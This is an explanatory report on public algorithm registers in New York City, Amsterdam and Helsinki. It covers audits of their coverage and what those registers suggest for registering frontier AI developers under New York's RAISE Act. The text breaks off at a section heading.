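# What government algorithm registers teach about registering frontier AI models and deployments

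## What algorithm registers and frontier AI registries record

An algorithm register is a published list of the algorithms or AI systems that a public body uses, with a fixed set of details about each one. Some governments call it an inventory. Many of the tools listed are automated decision systems, which are software that makes or helps to make decisions about people, whether or not it uses machine learning. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) traces the first significant example to a 2019 order by New York City's mayor. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers in September 2020, and the Netherlands launched a national one in 2022. By 2024 the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, had mapped 69 active repositories worldwide, according to *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026).

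Governments are now extending the idea to frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which only a few companies can build. A frontier AI registry is a government's list of those models or of the companies behind them. EconoTimes reported in *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) that by mid-November 2026 New York State had opened registration for the largest developers, who must file by January 1, 2027. Frontier registries look similar to city registers but differ in who fills in the form, whose systems it describes and who reads it. Those differences determine how far lessons from one apply to the other.

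### Entries, schemas and gaps

An entry is the record of one item in a register. In the US federal inventory, an entry is an agency's answers to a questionnaire about one use of AI, as Das, Vashistha and colleagues explain in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (2026). The schema is the set of fields on the questionnaire. The unit of registration is what counts as one entry, which may be a tool, a use, a model, a company or a computing cluster, and the choice of unit affects how long the list is. The federal inventory counts uses, so when two Department of Justice bureaus used the same commercial records-search product, the department had two entries titled "Thomson Reuters CLEAR".

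A register's coverage is the share of systems it should list that it does list. Measuring it requires looking beyond the register for missing systems, in contracts, budgets or the agency's own offices.

An entry can also be incomplete. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) distinguishes structural omission, where the schema has no field for a piece of information, from reporting omission, where the field exists but the agency left it empty. Fixing a structural omission requires a new form, while fixing a reporting omission requires pressure on whoever fills the form in. Finally, verification is a check of an entry, or of the whole list, by someone other than the body that reported it.

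### A sample entry from New York City

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), New York City's child-protection agency, uses a model called the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol Tool to rank open investigations by the risk of severe harm to a child. The tool has an entry in the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly report under the city's Local Law 35 of 2021. The report covers tools that use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method to make or assist decisions that materially affect the public. The entry opens with short fields.

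| Field | ACS's answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| First used | May 2018 | The model has been in use for years |
| Updated in 2025 | Yes | Older descriptions of it may be out of date |
| Purpose type | Performance evaluation | ACS classes it as a check on work; the form also offers "triage" and "risk management" |
| Computation type | Ranking | The output is an ordered list |
| Autonomy | Informative | The model takes no action; staff may use or ignore its output |
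| Frequency of use | Daily | It is part of routine work |
| Population impacted | Individuals | It affects people, not property or places; which people is left blank |
| Vendor | None | No outside company holds the details |

In the longer free-text fields that follow, ACS explains that on about the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. Each investigation is assigned the highest score among its children. A quality assurance unit has the staff to review about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and it picks those with the highest scores. ACS trained the model on 815,284 observations from closed investigations between 2012 and 2022 and held back another 205,241 for testing. The data come only from the agency's own administrative records, such as earlier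 investigations and time in foster care. In 2025 the agency retrained the model on newer cases and extended it to families on an alternative track called CARES.

This entry is fairly full. However, ACS tested its model on 205,241 observations, and the form has no place for the result. None of the 18 elements in the city's schema covers how often a tool is wrong, whether anyone has examined it for racial bias, whether the people it scores find out, or how they could object. These omissions are structural. The blank beside "Individuals" is a small reporting omission, since the city asks agencies to describe the people affected. The lack of detail in the data fields is partly structural and partly ACS's choice, because an agency may list either the variables in its model or broad categories of data, and ACS listed categories.

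The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025) reported some of the missing information, drawing on an internal audit that the news outlet obtained through a records request. The version of the model it describes predates the latest retraining, so the details may have changed. That version used 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age and a caretaker's mental health. ACS acknowledged in the audit that geography and similar variables could act as partial proxies for race, and that because severe harm is so rare, the model's predictions about hundreds of cases were more likely to be wrong than right. The form also left out an audit finding that favored the agency, which was that the model predicted past harm better than the criteria ACS had used before, such as whether a child was under one year old. ACS did not tell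 families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flagged a case.

The two accounts also differ in emphasis on what happens after the model flags a case. In the entry, ACS writes that reviewers follow up on gaps in routine documentation and practice, and that the model supports no decision about services beyond the choice of cases to review. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that reviewers may direct investigators to interview family members or refer the family to services. Both statements can be true, because reviewers rather than the model give those directions, but they would probably give a parent quite different ideas of the tool. The city's technology office gives agencies guidance and prepares their entries for publication. This is different from verifying the entries, which would involve inspecting the model or following a flagged case to its end.

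### Purposes and readers

The official purpose of most registers is to tell the public which systems officials use. A resident with a case before an agency needs plain language and a way to contest the result, while a journalist or researcher can do more with variables and error rates. Peljto and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, ask "transparent to whom?" Disclosure leads to accountability only if some audience can interpret the information and act on it.

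A register can also inform a regulator, and the public may then see very little of it. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) contrasts the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard with China's filing system, Beian. British central government departments describe their own algorithms on a standard template and publish the records in a searchable repository, and no regulator approves the records. In China, private firms file with the authorities if they offer AI services to the public, and the filing can include a security self-assessment specific to the type of algorithm. A firm that does not meet the requirements may be unable to launch its product. The public sees basic facts such as the developer's name and the algorithm's stated purpose.

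A register also affects the agency that owns the systems, which has to find them before it can list them and write down what each one is for, what law permits it and who manages its risks. That may be worth doing even if no outsider ever opens the register. The details useful for this purpose tend to be internal, such as which official is responsible. A 2025 proposal for a German national register, which Peljto and colleagues analyze, accordingly divides its 30 fields into public and internal ones.

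### What governments now propose to register

Registry designs for frontier AI differ over whether to list models or their developers. McKernon and colleagues propose a central government database in which developers must register each qualifying model before releasing it. An entry would give the model's size in parameters (the numbers inside a model that training adjusts), the computing power and data used to develop it, its security measures and the results of any safety tests. The database is meant to help officials track what models can do, identify which ones a rule covers, write better rules later and build expertise. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act instead registers companies that develop frontier models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. The New York State Senate's *Section 1428 Large frontier developer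 disclosure* (2026) requires each company to file its names, its offices, its main owners and three contact people. The regulator may require more, but nothing on the statute's list concerns a particular model.

Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. This total includes fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model after its main training run. Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2026) explains that one FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of decimal numbers. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies, and the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) sets this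 threshold at 10^26 operations. Lawmakers use compute thresholds as a rough proxy for how capable a model is.

A registry of computing power would list computing clusters, which are large groups of linked chips in data centers. Each entry might give the cluster's owner, location and capacity. Capacity is measured in operations per second, while training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A cluster of 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second has a capacity of 10^20 operations a second. At full speed, it would reach New York's threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs take longer because they use only part of a cluster's top speed. With a list of clusters, a government could see who is able to train a frontier model before anyone has done so.

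The European Union's AI Act bases registration on how a system is used. It requires a public database of high-risk AI systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring, welfare or policing. This comes closest to what cities already do, because each entry covers a specific use that affects particular people. However, Peljto and colleagues note that systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section closed to the public.

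### A government's own systems and a company's products

Government algorithm registers and frontier AI registries differ mainly in who owns the systems they list. A city lists the many systems it has built or bought, which are scattered across departments that may not think of their software as algorithms. New York City's 2025 report lists 86 tools from 19 agencies. A frontier registry requires a few private companies to report their own products to the state. Finding these companies is easier than getting accurate information from them, because they know far more about their models than any regulator does and have commercial reasons to withhold information.

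The form also works less well for a frontier model. "Purpose" and "population impacted" are sensible questions about the ACS tool, which does one thing to one group of people, but a general model has no single purpose. When New York City's technology office tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant, for example, it had to report uses ranging from analyzing survey results to writing social media content. A registry would probably learn more by asking the developer of such a model what it can do, and how the company knows, than by asking what it is for.

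Accounts of government registers describe three recurring problems, which are inconsistent definitions, vendor secrecy and incomplete disclosure. New York City's guidance counts a logistic regression, a statistical method for estimating the chance of an outcome, as a reportable tool if an agency uses it to prioritize clients. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act give the same method as an example of something that is not AI, as Peljto and colleagues point out. Vendor secrecy limited what New York City reported about its MyCity chatbot, which ran on Microsoft and OpenAI technology. The city reported only that the training data were "proprietary to the vendor". An agency can honestly give that answer about another company's product, but a frontier developer can't give it about its own model, so the dispute in a frontier registry is over what the state may demand and what it may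 publish. Incomplete disclosure includes fields left blank, information the register has no field for, and systems that nobody listed.

Evidence about these troubles comes in several forms. People who took part in the first city inventories have described the process from the inside. Auditors have compared lists with the systems that agencies run, which is the most direct way to measure coverage. Researchers have examined thousands of entries to see which fields agencies fill in, although this method misses systems that nobody listed. They have also used interviews and experiments to study the staff who write entries and the people who are supposed to read them. Frontier registries are too new for most of these methods, so the case for them rests mainly on comparisons with industries where registration is routine, such as drugs and chemicals, and on the wording of new laws and the first filings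 under them.

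## First-hand accounts of the first city inventories in New York, Amsterdam and Helsinki

Between 2017 and 2020, New York City, Amsterdam and Helsinki each tried to tell the public which algorithms they used. The first-hand accounts come from members of New York's task force, the officials who chaired it, campaigners who testified before it and the civil servants behind the European registers. Most of them had a stake in the events they describe. As insiders, they are good witnesses to motives and to how a process broke down. But we can't tell from their accounts how common such breakdowns are, because three pioneering cities are not a representative sample and people have little reason to write about a register that opened without trouble.

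### The 2017 bill in New York

In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the New York City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill on agencies that used algorithms to target services, impose penalties or police people. *New York City Council Hearing on Algorithmic Transparency Bill* (Privacy Research Group, 2017) explains that the bill would have required these agencies to publish their source code, run data sets submitted by the public through the algorithm and return the output. A resident could then have altered one detail of an invented case and checked whether the result changed. Vacca, who was in his last term, had been unable to answer constituents' questions about decisions made with city software, according to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019). This "shadow report", which critics of the process wrote as a counterpart to the city's official report, includes a detailed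 chronology of what followed.

City technology officials objected to the bill at a hearing in October. They argued that publishing code would create a security risk and that people who understood an algorithm could game it. They also thought the duty was far too broad. According to *My notes of the NYCC Tech Committee meeting*, by an attendee, abehmiel, they complained that the city would have to release a deluge of information, most of it unrelated to the services people cared about. The notes, which come with a warning that they may contain errors, also record that the city had no comprehensive list even of its own data analytics teams. If that is right, an inventory would have been difficult whatever the law required.

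The technology industry was wary too. Tech:NYC, a trade group whose paying members included Google and Facebook, suggested there could be better ways to address the concerns behind the bill (NYU ITP, *A Case for Clarity in the Age of Algorithmic Injustice*). Most speakers from the public supported the bill. One of them, the director of the civic technology group BetaNYC, argued that trade secrets should never stand in the way of an accountable city government (Hidalgo, 2017, *Testimony for Intro 1696-2017 (Open Algorithms Bill)*).

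The council rewrote the bill several times that autumn. One draft dropped the demand for code and instead required the mayor to publish a list of every automated decision system that agencies used, with its purpose and the decisions it helped to make. That draft also required the mayor to publish either a plan for releasing technical details or the reasons for withholding them. The final version, introduced on December 7, did not require any disclosure and only created a task force. The council passed it 47 to 0 four days later, and it became Local Law 49 of 2018 without the mayor's signature.

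Accounts differ on who defeated the requirement to publish source code. ArtsJournal's *New York City's Bold, Flawed Attempt to Make Algorithms Accountable* (2017), drawing on testimony and on people involved in the negotiations, describes resistance from technology companies and from policy experts worried about security and fraud. InfoQ (2018) reported the companies' argument that they might have to reveal proprietary information. Greyerbiehl (2020), in *Automated Decision Systems Task Force*, puts more weight on opposition from the mayor's administration, which feared that publishing code would break its contracts with vendors.

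These objections are reasonable against publishing source code but much weaker against publishing a list of tools. An attacker learns very little from a tool's name and purpose, and a company would struggle to call them a trade secret. The council dropped the list anyway, a change that Richardson attributes only to "legislative negotiations". This was probably the more damaging concession, because the new task force then spent 18 months asking for that list.

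### A task force without a list

Local Law 49 required the task force to make recommendations on six subjects, including how a person could get an explanation of an automated decision, how the city could detect disproportionate effects on groups such as racial minorities, and how the public could "meaningfully assess" each system. The law gave the task force no power to demand documents. It also exempted proprietary information from disclosure and let the chair restrict attendance at meetings where such information might come up (New York City Council, *A Local Law in relation to automated decision systems used by agencies*, 2017). The city could therefore withhold vendor material from the task force's own members as well as the public.

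Mayor Bill de Blasio appointed the task force in May 2018. It ended up with 17 members and three co-chairs, none of whom were paid for the work. The co-chairs were city officials, and the members included representatives of the police and other agencies, academics, civil rights advocates and the head of Tech:NYC. They began with the definition of an automated decision system and were still arguing about it the following spring.

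Albert Fox Cahn, who sat in for the director of a Muslim civil rights organization, described the experience in Fast Company's *The first effort to regulate AI was a spectacular failure*. Members wanted data on how real systems performed, and Cahn wrote that the city delayed and then, by the spring of 2019, refused outright. Cahn also alleged that the city already had model cards for dozens of systems. A model card is a short document that gives a model's intended use, performance and the data used to train and evaluate it. A city spokesman replied, in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn*, that Cahn had attended only three of several dozen meetings and events and had "completely misrepresented the facts".

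The spokesman had a point about attendance, since Cahn stopped going in January 2019 and the account of that spring is second-hand. But the main allegation doesn't depend on Cahn. On April 4, 2019, the task force's chair, Jeff Thamkittikasem, testified to the city council that the city did not plan to produce a list of its systems for the task force or the public. Under questioning, the chairs admitted that the task force had not agreed on a definition and had not examined a single city system. A non-government member told the same hearing that the task force could not do its job without this information. The claim about model cards does rest on Cahn's word. If true, it would mean that the city was withholding finished documents rather than avoiding the work of creating them.

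A week after the hearing, the AI Now Institute, a research group whose co-founder Meredith Whittaker sat on the task force, published its own chart of systems in use in New York, drawn from press reports and public documents. The chart could include only systems that someone had already noticed, but it showed that a partial list could be compiled without the city's help or an agreed definition.

In its official report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) says that some members had thought it essential to review systems in use, while others doubted that this was legally possible or that anyone could say which systems met the definition. The task force eventually worked out a procedure for legal review and looked at one example each from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. The report names the departments but not the systems, and it does not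 describe anything the members learned from them. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* reports that a city spokesperson still cited the four reviews to defend the process.

The report came out on November 19, 2019. Its main proposal was a central office to guide agencies, collect information from them about their highest-priority systems and publish that information "when possible". The task force included only recommendations that had reached consensus. Some members had wanted the office to have enforcement powers, and some had wanted agencies to report a detailed set of facts about each system, including evaluations. Others disagreed, so the report left out both ideas. Because several members represented agencies, the consensus rule came close to giving the agencies a veto over their own reporting duties.

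Whittaker told WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019) that the report "could have been written without a task force convened". This seems fair to the recommendations, which are general advice about managing technology and hardly ever rely on facts about New York's systems. It is less fair to the chapter on challenges, where the task force sets out its disagreements quite candidly.

On the day of the report, de Blasio created the post of Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, whose holder published a first summary of "high priority" tools in 2020. The next mayor, Eric Adams, folded the job into another office. Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer, explained in *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency* (Wray, 2022) that the original office had one or two people, who could not manage the workload. A council member had meanwhile proposed yearly reports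 by every agency, which the city later required through Local Law 35.

### Would a spreadsheet count?

Local Law 49 defined automated decision systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms" used "to make or assist in making decisions". City officials on the task force argued that this would cover almost everything on an office computer. The official report gives the example of an employee who adds up numbers with a spreadsheet formula and looks at the total, which the definition would include if read literally. According to Cahn, officials warned that every calculator and Excel file would need approval, and they preferred to limit the rules to algorithms and advanced machine learning.

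Members from outside government replied that a simple tool can do serious harm. Whittaker argued that a system's context and purpose should decide whether it counts, so a spreadsheet sometimes would. MuckRock gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors in someone's eligibility for benefits. Such a formula might award points for income, household size and disability and reject everyone who scores below ten. It would decide who gets help just as a neural network would, and one wrong cell reference could cut off hundreds of people. An old model can also have large effects. At the 2017 hearing, according to abehmiel's notes, a research scientist criticized the city for still planning fire services with a model from the research organization RAND that had not changed since the 1970s.

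The members' argument is a sufficient reason to reject the officials' narrow alternative, because a rule limited to machine learning would leave out harmful tools for a reason unrelated to the harm. But the officials' worry about volume remains. Knowing that some spreadsheets are dangerous doesn't help an agency with thousands of them decide which ones to report.

The officials' argument also has a weakness. Besides the broad definition, Local Law 49 defined an "agency automated decision system" as one that an agency uses for decisions about rules, policies or actions "that impact the public". The recommendations on explanations, bias, harm and public information all concerned this narrower group, which excludes a spreadsheet that tracks office supplies. Many mundane tools would still qualify, because "assist" and "impact" are vague words, but the calculator was never a realistic example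 of what the city would have had to disclose.

Both camps eventually proposed a broad definition followed by a filter. In 2018, outside advocates suggested that the law should cover tools used in decisions that affect human welfare. Greyerbiehl notes that they agreed on this wording within weeks. Their job was easier than the task force's, since they shared a goal and none of them would have to run the system. Their later proposal, in the shadow report, would let agencies exclude whole categories of tool, such as short-lived Excel formulas that inform no significant policy decision. Each agency would publish its exclusions with reasons, and residents could challenge them. The official report instead recommends that a central office write guidelines for ranking systems by priority, using factors such as how complex a system is, how easily staff can explain it, whether it uses personal information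 and how badly it could affect someone's liberty or finances.

The proposals differed in who could see which systems were filtered out. Under the advocates' version, an agency would have had to state publicly that it considered its benefits spreadsheet too trivial to list. The task force's version let the public comment on the guidelines, but a system that ranked low might never appear. Publishing a list of exclusions is an easy safeguard, and it solves the volume problem because one line can cover ten thousand spreadsheets.

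The dispute over the definition also cannot fully explain the missing inventory. Some officials said they could not choose examples without a definition, while other members wanted examples to help settle the definition. The city could have started with tools that everyone agreed were covered, such as the algorithm that matches children to high schools or the police department's predictive software. Martha Norrick, then New York's chief analytics officer, was still worrying in 2022 about having to disclose an algorithm "anytime somebody sorts a spreadsheet". By then the city had been publishing lists of tools for two years without settling the definition.

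A frontier registry can avoid most of this problem by using a compute threshold, because building a spreadsheet takes far fewer than 10^26 operations. The problem returns in registers of high-risk uses, where lawmakers again have to decide whether to include simple scoring formulas for job applicants or welfare claimants.

### Vendor secrecy and attempts to end it

A government can lose control of information about a tool when it signs the contract. If the contract protects the vendor's code as confidential, a later duty to publish it puts the agency in breach, as the New York administration feared in 2017. If the contract doesn't require the vendor to provide test results or a description of the training data, the agency may have nothing to publish. Its staff may not understand the product either. AI Now Institute's *New York City Automated Decision System Task Force Comments Compilation*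 (2019) described many such tools as "inscrutable to the government officials that will use the technology".

The vendor can also claim a trade secret when someone asks about a particular case. A Legal Aid lawyer who defended criminal cases in New York wrote in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) that defendants regularly could not get information they needed to cross-examine computer-derived evidence, because the developer called it proprietary. AI Now argued that vendors often make such claims with no evidence that an inspection would help a competitor. Challenging a claim takes a lawsuit, so even a weak claim can keep the information secret.

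Claims of commercial secrecy can hide the existence of a tool as well as its workings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, counted at least 29 automated systems across more than 20 agencies in Washington, D.C. Wray reports that it could not complete the count because many agencies refused to share information, citing companies' trade secrets or other commercial protections.

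Some of the secrecy came from the agencies themselves rather than their vendors. Nextgov attributes the missing New York list partly to agencies being used to keeping vendor details secret. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, sued the New York police after the department refused its request for records on predictive policing and rejected an appeal. A court ordered the release of many of the records a little over a year later, and the police took almost another year to produce some of them. The city medical examiner's laboratory wrote its own program for analyzing difficult DNA samples and kept the code secret for years, until a federal judge lifted a protective order in October 2017 at the request of ProPublica, which published *New York City Moves to Create Accountability for Algorithms*. By then, the city had used the program in thousands of criminal cases, and scientific experts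 and former laboratory employees had questioned it.

The most direct remedy is a statute like Idaho's, which in 2019 barred vendors of pretrial risk assessments, tools that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or miss court, from claiming trade secrecy. The more common proposal is for governments to require disclosure when they buy a system. Richardson's shadow report suggests that New York require vendors to supply documents under every contract. Vendors would have to describe their data sets, explain in plain language how the system reaches its results, and hand over any tests for bias or accuracy, along with their marketing claims so that these could be checked against the tests. One expert told Government Technology that none of this requires source code, because people mainly need to know what information the system uses and which criteria it applies.

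Vendors may refuse to do business with a city that demands disclosure, an objection that Fordham IPLJ's *New York City's Push for Accountable Algorithms* (2018) raised against the original bill. The objection is strong when a city demands that vendors publish their code. It is much weaker when the city asks for test results, especially if that city has one of the largest municipal budgets in the world. A small town buying the same product has little bargaining power. One solution is for governments to ask the same questions together. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies begun in San José, California, has a standard fact sheet for vendors to fill in. Vendors know the answers, but what they write remains their own account until somebody checks it.

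Amsterdam partly tested whether suppliers would accept tougher terms. Its contracts now specify that the city owns all data generated in a project. Douwe Schmidt, the city's data ethicist, said this was "quite a big shock" for suppliers, who were used to owning the data and earning steady income from customers who could not easily leave. The terms address dependence on a vendor more directly than secrecy, because a city can own every record a system produces and still not know how the model weighs them.

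The contract remedies take effect only when an agency signs or renews a contract, so they do little for tools already in use. They also work only if the government is a customer. A state that registers frontier developers may buy nothing from them, and would then have to rely on legislation, as Idaho did.

### The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers

Amsterdam and Helsinki avoided New York's long argument by publishing first. In September 2020 they opened registers that described only a few algorithms each, and departments could choose whether to take part. *Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) found eight entries in all. Helsinki had five, mostly chatbots for city services. Amsterdam had three: an automated parking control system, a tool that routed complaints about public space to the right department, and a model that estimated the probability that someone was illegally renting out a home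 to tourists. Neither city listed any system for policing or detecting welfare fraud.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi praised the registers in an editorial less than a month after they opened. In the passages that Cath and Jansen quote, he described AI as a utility that can help run complicated cities, and he valued the registers for presenting it as ordinary rather than as a science-fiction threat. He thought residents who could see the systems could influence how they behave. He also expected a deterrent effect, because knowing that "someone may be watching" would improve officials' choices about AI. The registers were small, but he thought the cities could "easily" add more entries.

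Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork in the Netherlands, thought this far too generous. They argued that the Dutch distrusted government algorithms for sound reasons, not because of robots in films. A court had recently ruled against a national system for detecting welfare fraud on human rights grounds. In 2021 the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Cath and Jansen argued that a register of parking cameras and complaint sorters made AI look harmless by leaving out the uses that had hurt people. They called this "ethics theater", by analogy with airport security measures that reassure travelers without protecting them. They also objected that a city registers a system only after deciding to use it, which skips the question of whether it should.

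No city register could have fixed some of the problems raised in this criticism. The tax office and the police are not departments of the city of Amsterdam, so the city could not list their systems as its own. The gap still matters to residents. Amsterdam listed an experiment in monitoring crowds with cameras, but the police, who were trying out facial recognition in the same places, did not appear in the register. Someone who looked up the cameras there might reasonably have assumed that the register covered all the monitoring.

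Cath and Jansen also predicted that the most sensitive systems were unlikely ever to appear, which proved partly wrong. Wray found that by December 2022 Amsterdam's entries included a tool for the early detection of poverty risk and a personalized approach to reducing serious crime. Floridi's "easily" also proved too optimistic, since each city had just seven entries more than two years after the launch. Testing the deterrent effect would take a case in which officials changed or abandoned a system because they would have to register it. Cath and Jansen considered it too early to assess the registers' benefits, but they pointed to research in which watching the powerful was often not enough to hold them to account. Those watching tend to be a few overworked campaigners and journalists.

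Cath and Jansen also noticed that Amsterdam had taken two entries off the register's main page between January and August 2021. One was the crowd-monitoring experiment, which checked whether people were keeping 1.5 meters apart during the pandemic. Its page was still online for anyone who had the address. They could not find out why the city had removed the entries. The end of a trial would be an innocent reason, but people filmed during the trial have just as much interest in it afterward. New York's task force had recommended a remedy in 2019, when it proposed keeping old versions of every published record and marking what had changed.

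Amsterdam's officials were not much more satisfied than their critics. "We're not happy yet with where we are," Schmidt said in 2022. The city had "a lot of hidden algorithms", by which Schmidt meant decision rules once written into code that the organization now had to find and explain. Staff had built the public website quickly and deliberately released it unfinished, so that academics and campaigners could say what was missing. Finding and documenting the algorithms was harder and took a great deal of staff time. Schmidt still thought the website had been worth building first, because it helped persuade colleagues that the city should document its algorithms in a standard way.

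Schmidt also described a "mutual stranglehold" in which officials who expect criticism publish only what they are sure of, and researchers are frustrated to receive finished work they can no longer influence. This describes New York's task force fairly well. However, the explanation is convenient for Schmidt, whose register had just been criticized, and it doesn't explain why the first entries were so uncontroversial.

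Mikko Rusama, Helsinki's chief digital officer, said the city's list was short because Helsinki did not yet use much AI and European privacy law strictly limited the use of data for sensitive purposes. The register also covered only AI, so it would have excluded the kind of hard-coded rule that troubled Schmidt. A short register may therefore mean that officials left out the awkward systems, have not found them yet, or have few to find, and readers cannot tell which from the entries.

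## Audits that compared government registers with the systems in use

Comparing a register with a second record of what the government runs is the surest way to learn why the register is short. Suppose an auditor searches an agency's contracts and finds 40 systems, of which the register lists 30. The register then covers about 75 percent of the agency's systems, as long as the agency registers the systems it built as reliably as those it bought. Hardly anyone has done this calculation in full. Auditors and journalists have instead used whatever record was available, such as an agency's internal files, a public contract or a survey. With such records, it is much easier to prove that a system is missing from a register than that the register is complete.

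### New York City's Local Law 35

New York City agencies have to report a tool under Local Law 35 only if it meets three criteria, according to the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation, which collects the yearly reports. The tool must use machine learning or a similar method of data analysis. It must make or assist decisions about policies and how to carry them out. Those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

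The test settles much of what the city's task force had argued about, and the result is closer to the city officials' position than to their critics'. Antivirus software that learns from data meets the first criterion but fails the third. The benefits spreadsheet that worried the task force's outside members would meet the second and third criteria but could easily fail the first, because adding up points is not obviously predictive analytics.

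Agencies reported 31 tools for 2022, 46 for 2023, 55 for 2024 and 86 for 2025. The 2025 figures came out in March 2026, and Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) still treated them as the latest in November. Of the 58 agencies that took part, 19 reported tools, and three offices (the health department, the mayor's office and the technology office itself) accounted for 37 of the 86. The other 39 agencies, including the Housing Authority, the Department of Probation and the Department of Buildings, reported none. Publishing the zeros lets readers see which agencies answered and challenge answers that seem implausible.

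The technology office presents the 56 percent rise in 2025 as a sign of growing transparency, but it could also mean that agencies are using more AI. The totals can't distinguish between the two explanations. The entries partly can, because each gives the date of first use. If a tool was first used in 2021 but first appears in the 2025 report, it went unreported for several years.

In October 2024 Alex Foard, an official at New York City's technology office, told the city council that agencies had achieved "100% compliance" for four years running (*Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology*, on citymeetings.nyc, which transcribes the city's public meetings). Two of those years predate Local Law 35 and fall under an earlier mayoral order. Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, then asked how the office made sure that agencies were disclosing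 everything. Foard answered that each agency certifies its own return by December 31 and the office has until March 31 to collate and review the returns (*Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports*, also on citymeetings.nyc). Staff explain the law to agencies and sometimes discuss a submission with them, but each agency is responsible for identifying its tools, and the office accepts its certification.

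"Compliance" here measures how many agencies responded. All of them did, which is a real achievement, but that doesn't show what share of their systems they reported.

### The state comptroller's audits

In an audit published in 2023, New York State's comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, checked what New York City agencies had reported about their algorithmic tools. The audit covered January 2019 to November 2022 and sampled four agencies: child services, the police, the schools and the Department of Buildings. According to *State comptroller*, a report in the New York political magazine City & State, agencies reported 23 tools to the city's central office in 2020, but the office published only 16. Some of the missing tools belonged to the Department of Probation, which had reported them but was then advised that they did not need to be disclosed.

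The central office therefore left out nearly a third of the tools that agencies had reported to it. It may have had good reasons, but someone reading the published list could not know that anything had been removed. The early reports gave the number of tools identified beside the number reported. When Gutiérrez asked in 2024 why the newer reports had dropped the first figure, Foard attributed the change to the switch from the mayor's order to Local Law 35. Restoring that figure would let readers see how many tools had been left out.

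The auditors also found that the schools were using Teach to One 360, which uses AI to create personalized lesson plans, and had not reported it to the central office. Tools in a pilot phase could go undisclosed. None of the four agencies had a formal policy for tracking the purposes or results of its tools, and only child services kept detailed records of its AI. The police told the auditors that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, had evaluated their facial recognition tool, but the auditors found no evidence that the police had reviewed that evaluation or decided how accurate the tool needed to be. City Hall replied that much of the audit concerned the previous administration, and that merging the city's technology agencies had put it in a strong position to coordinate AI.

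The city requires facade inspections every five years for buildings over six stories. The Department of Buildings allows inspectors to use AI tools to look for defects, in addition to any hands-on inspection. It does not require them to report this, according to The Forum, a local newspaper. The department told the auditors that it used no AI itself and did not consider itself responsible for overseeing the inspectors' use of it. As a result, it does not know whether many inspectors use AI, or which tools they use.

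The department may be right to report zero on a literal reading of the law, since an inspector's software is not the agency's tool, but that distinction matters much less to someone walking under the wall. At the 2024 hearing, Gutiérrez asked why the facade tools were not in the city's report. Foard replied that the decision was the department's and agreed to look at it again. The department still reported zero for 2025.

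In August 2026, DiNapoli's office reported that, as of April, the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations, according to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication. The city had written definitions of AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks, although agencies' participation in some of those assessments was voluntary. It still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, and the auditors reported continuing disagreement over what counts as AI. A spokesperson for the technology office told City & State (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026) that the office was reviewing the findings, and pointed to the record number of tools in the latest report. A record number doesn't show that the inventory is closer to complete, because the number of unreported tools can rise in the same year.

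### The Office of Algorithmic Accountability

By the time of the follow-up, the city was supposed to have an office that could check agencies' claims. In November 2025 the city council unanimously passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act. City & State (2025) counted this as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. One bill creates an independent office to audit and monitor agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints from the public. Another sets citywide standards, including for fairness testing and independent evaluation. The third requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment, according to the New York City Council (2025).

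The city had to create the office by June 2026. That summer, City Hall told City & State that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six positions. By the August audit, City Hall had announced nothing further about the office's work or plans.

Six people could do much more than the one or two who ran the city's first algorithms office. Each year, they could check a few agencies' reports against contracts and software licenses. The list required by the third bill is less promising as a measure of coverage because it will contain only systems that the office has already seen. A tool that an agency adopted years ago may never go through a pre-deployment assessment, so the list may omit it.

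### Outside checks in New York State and California

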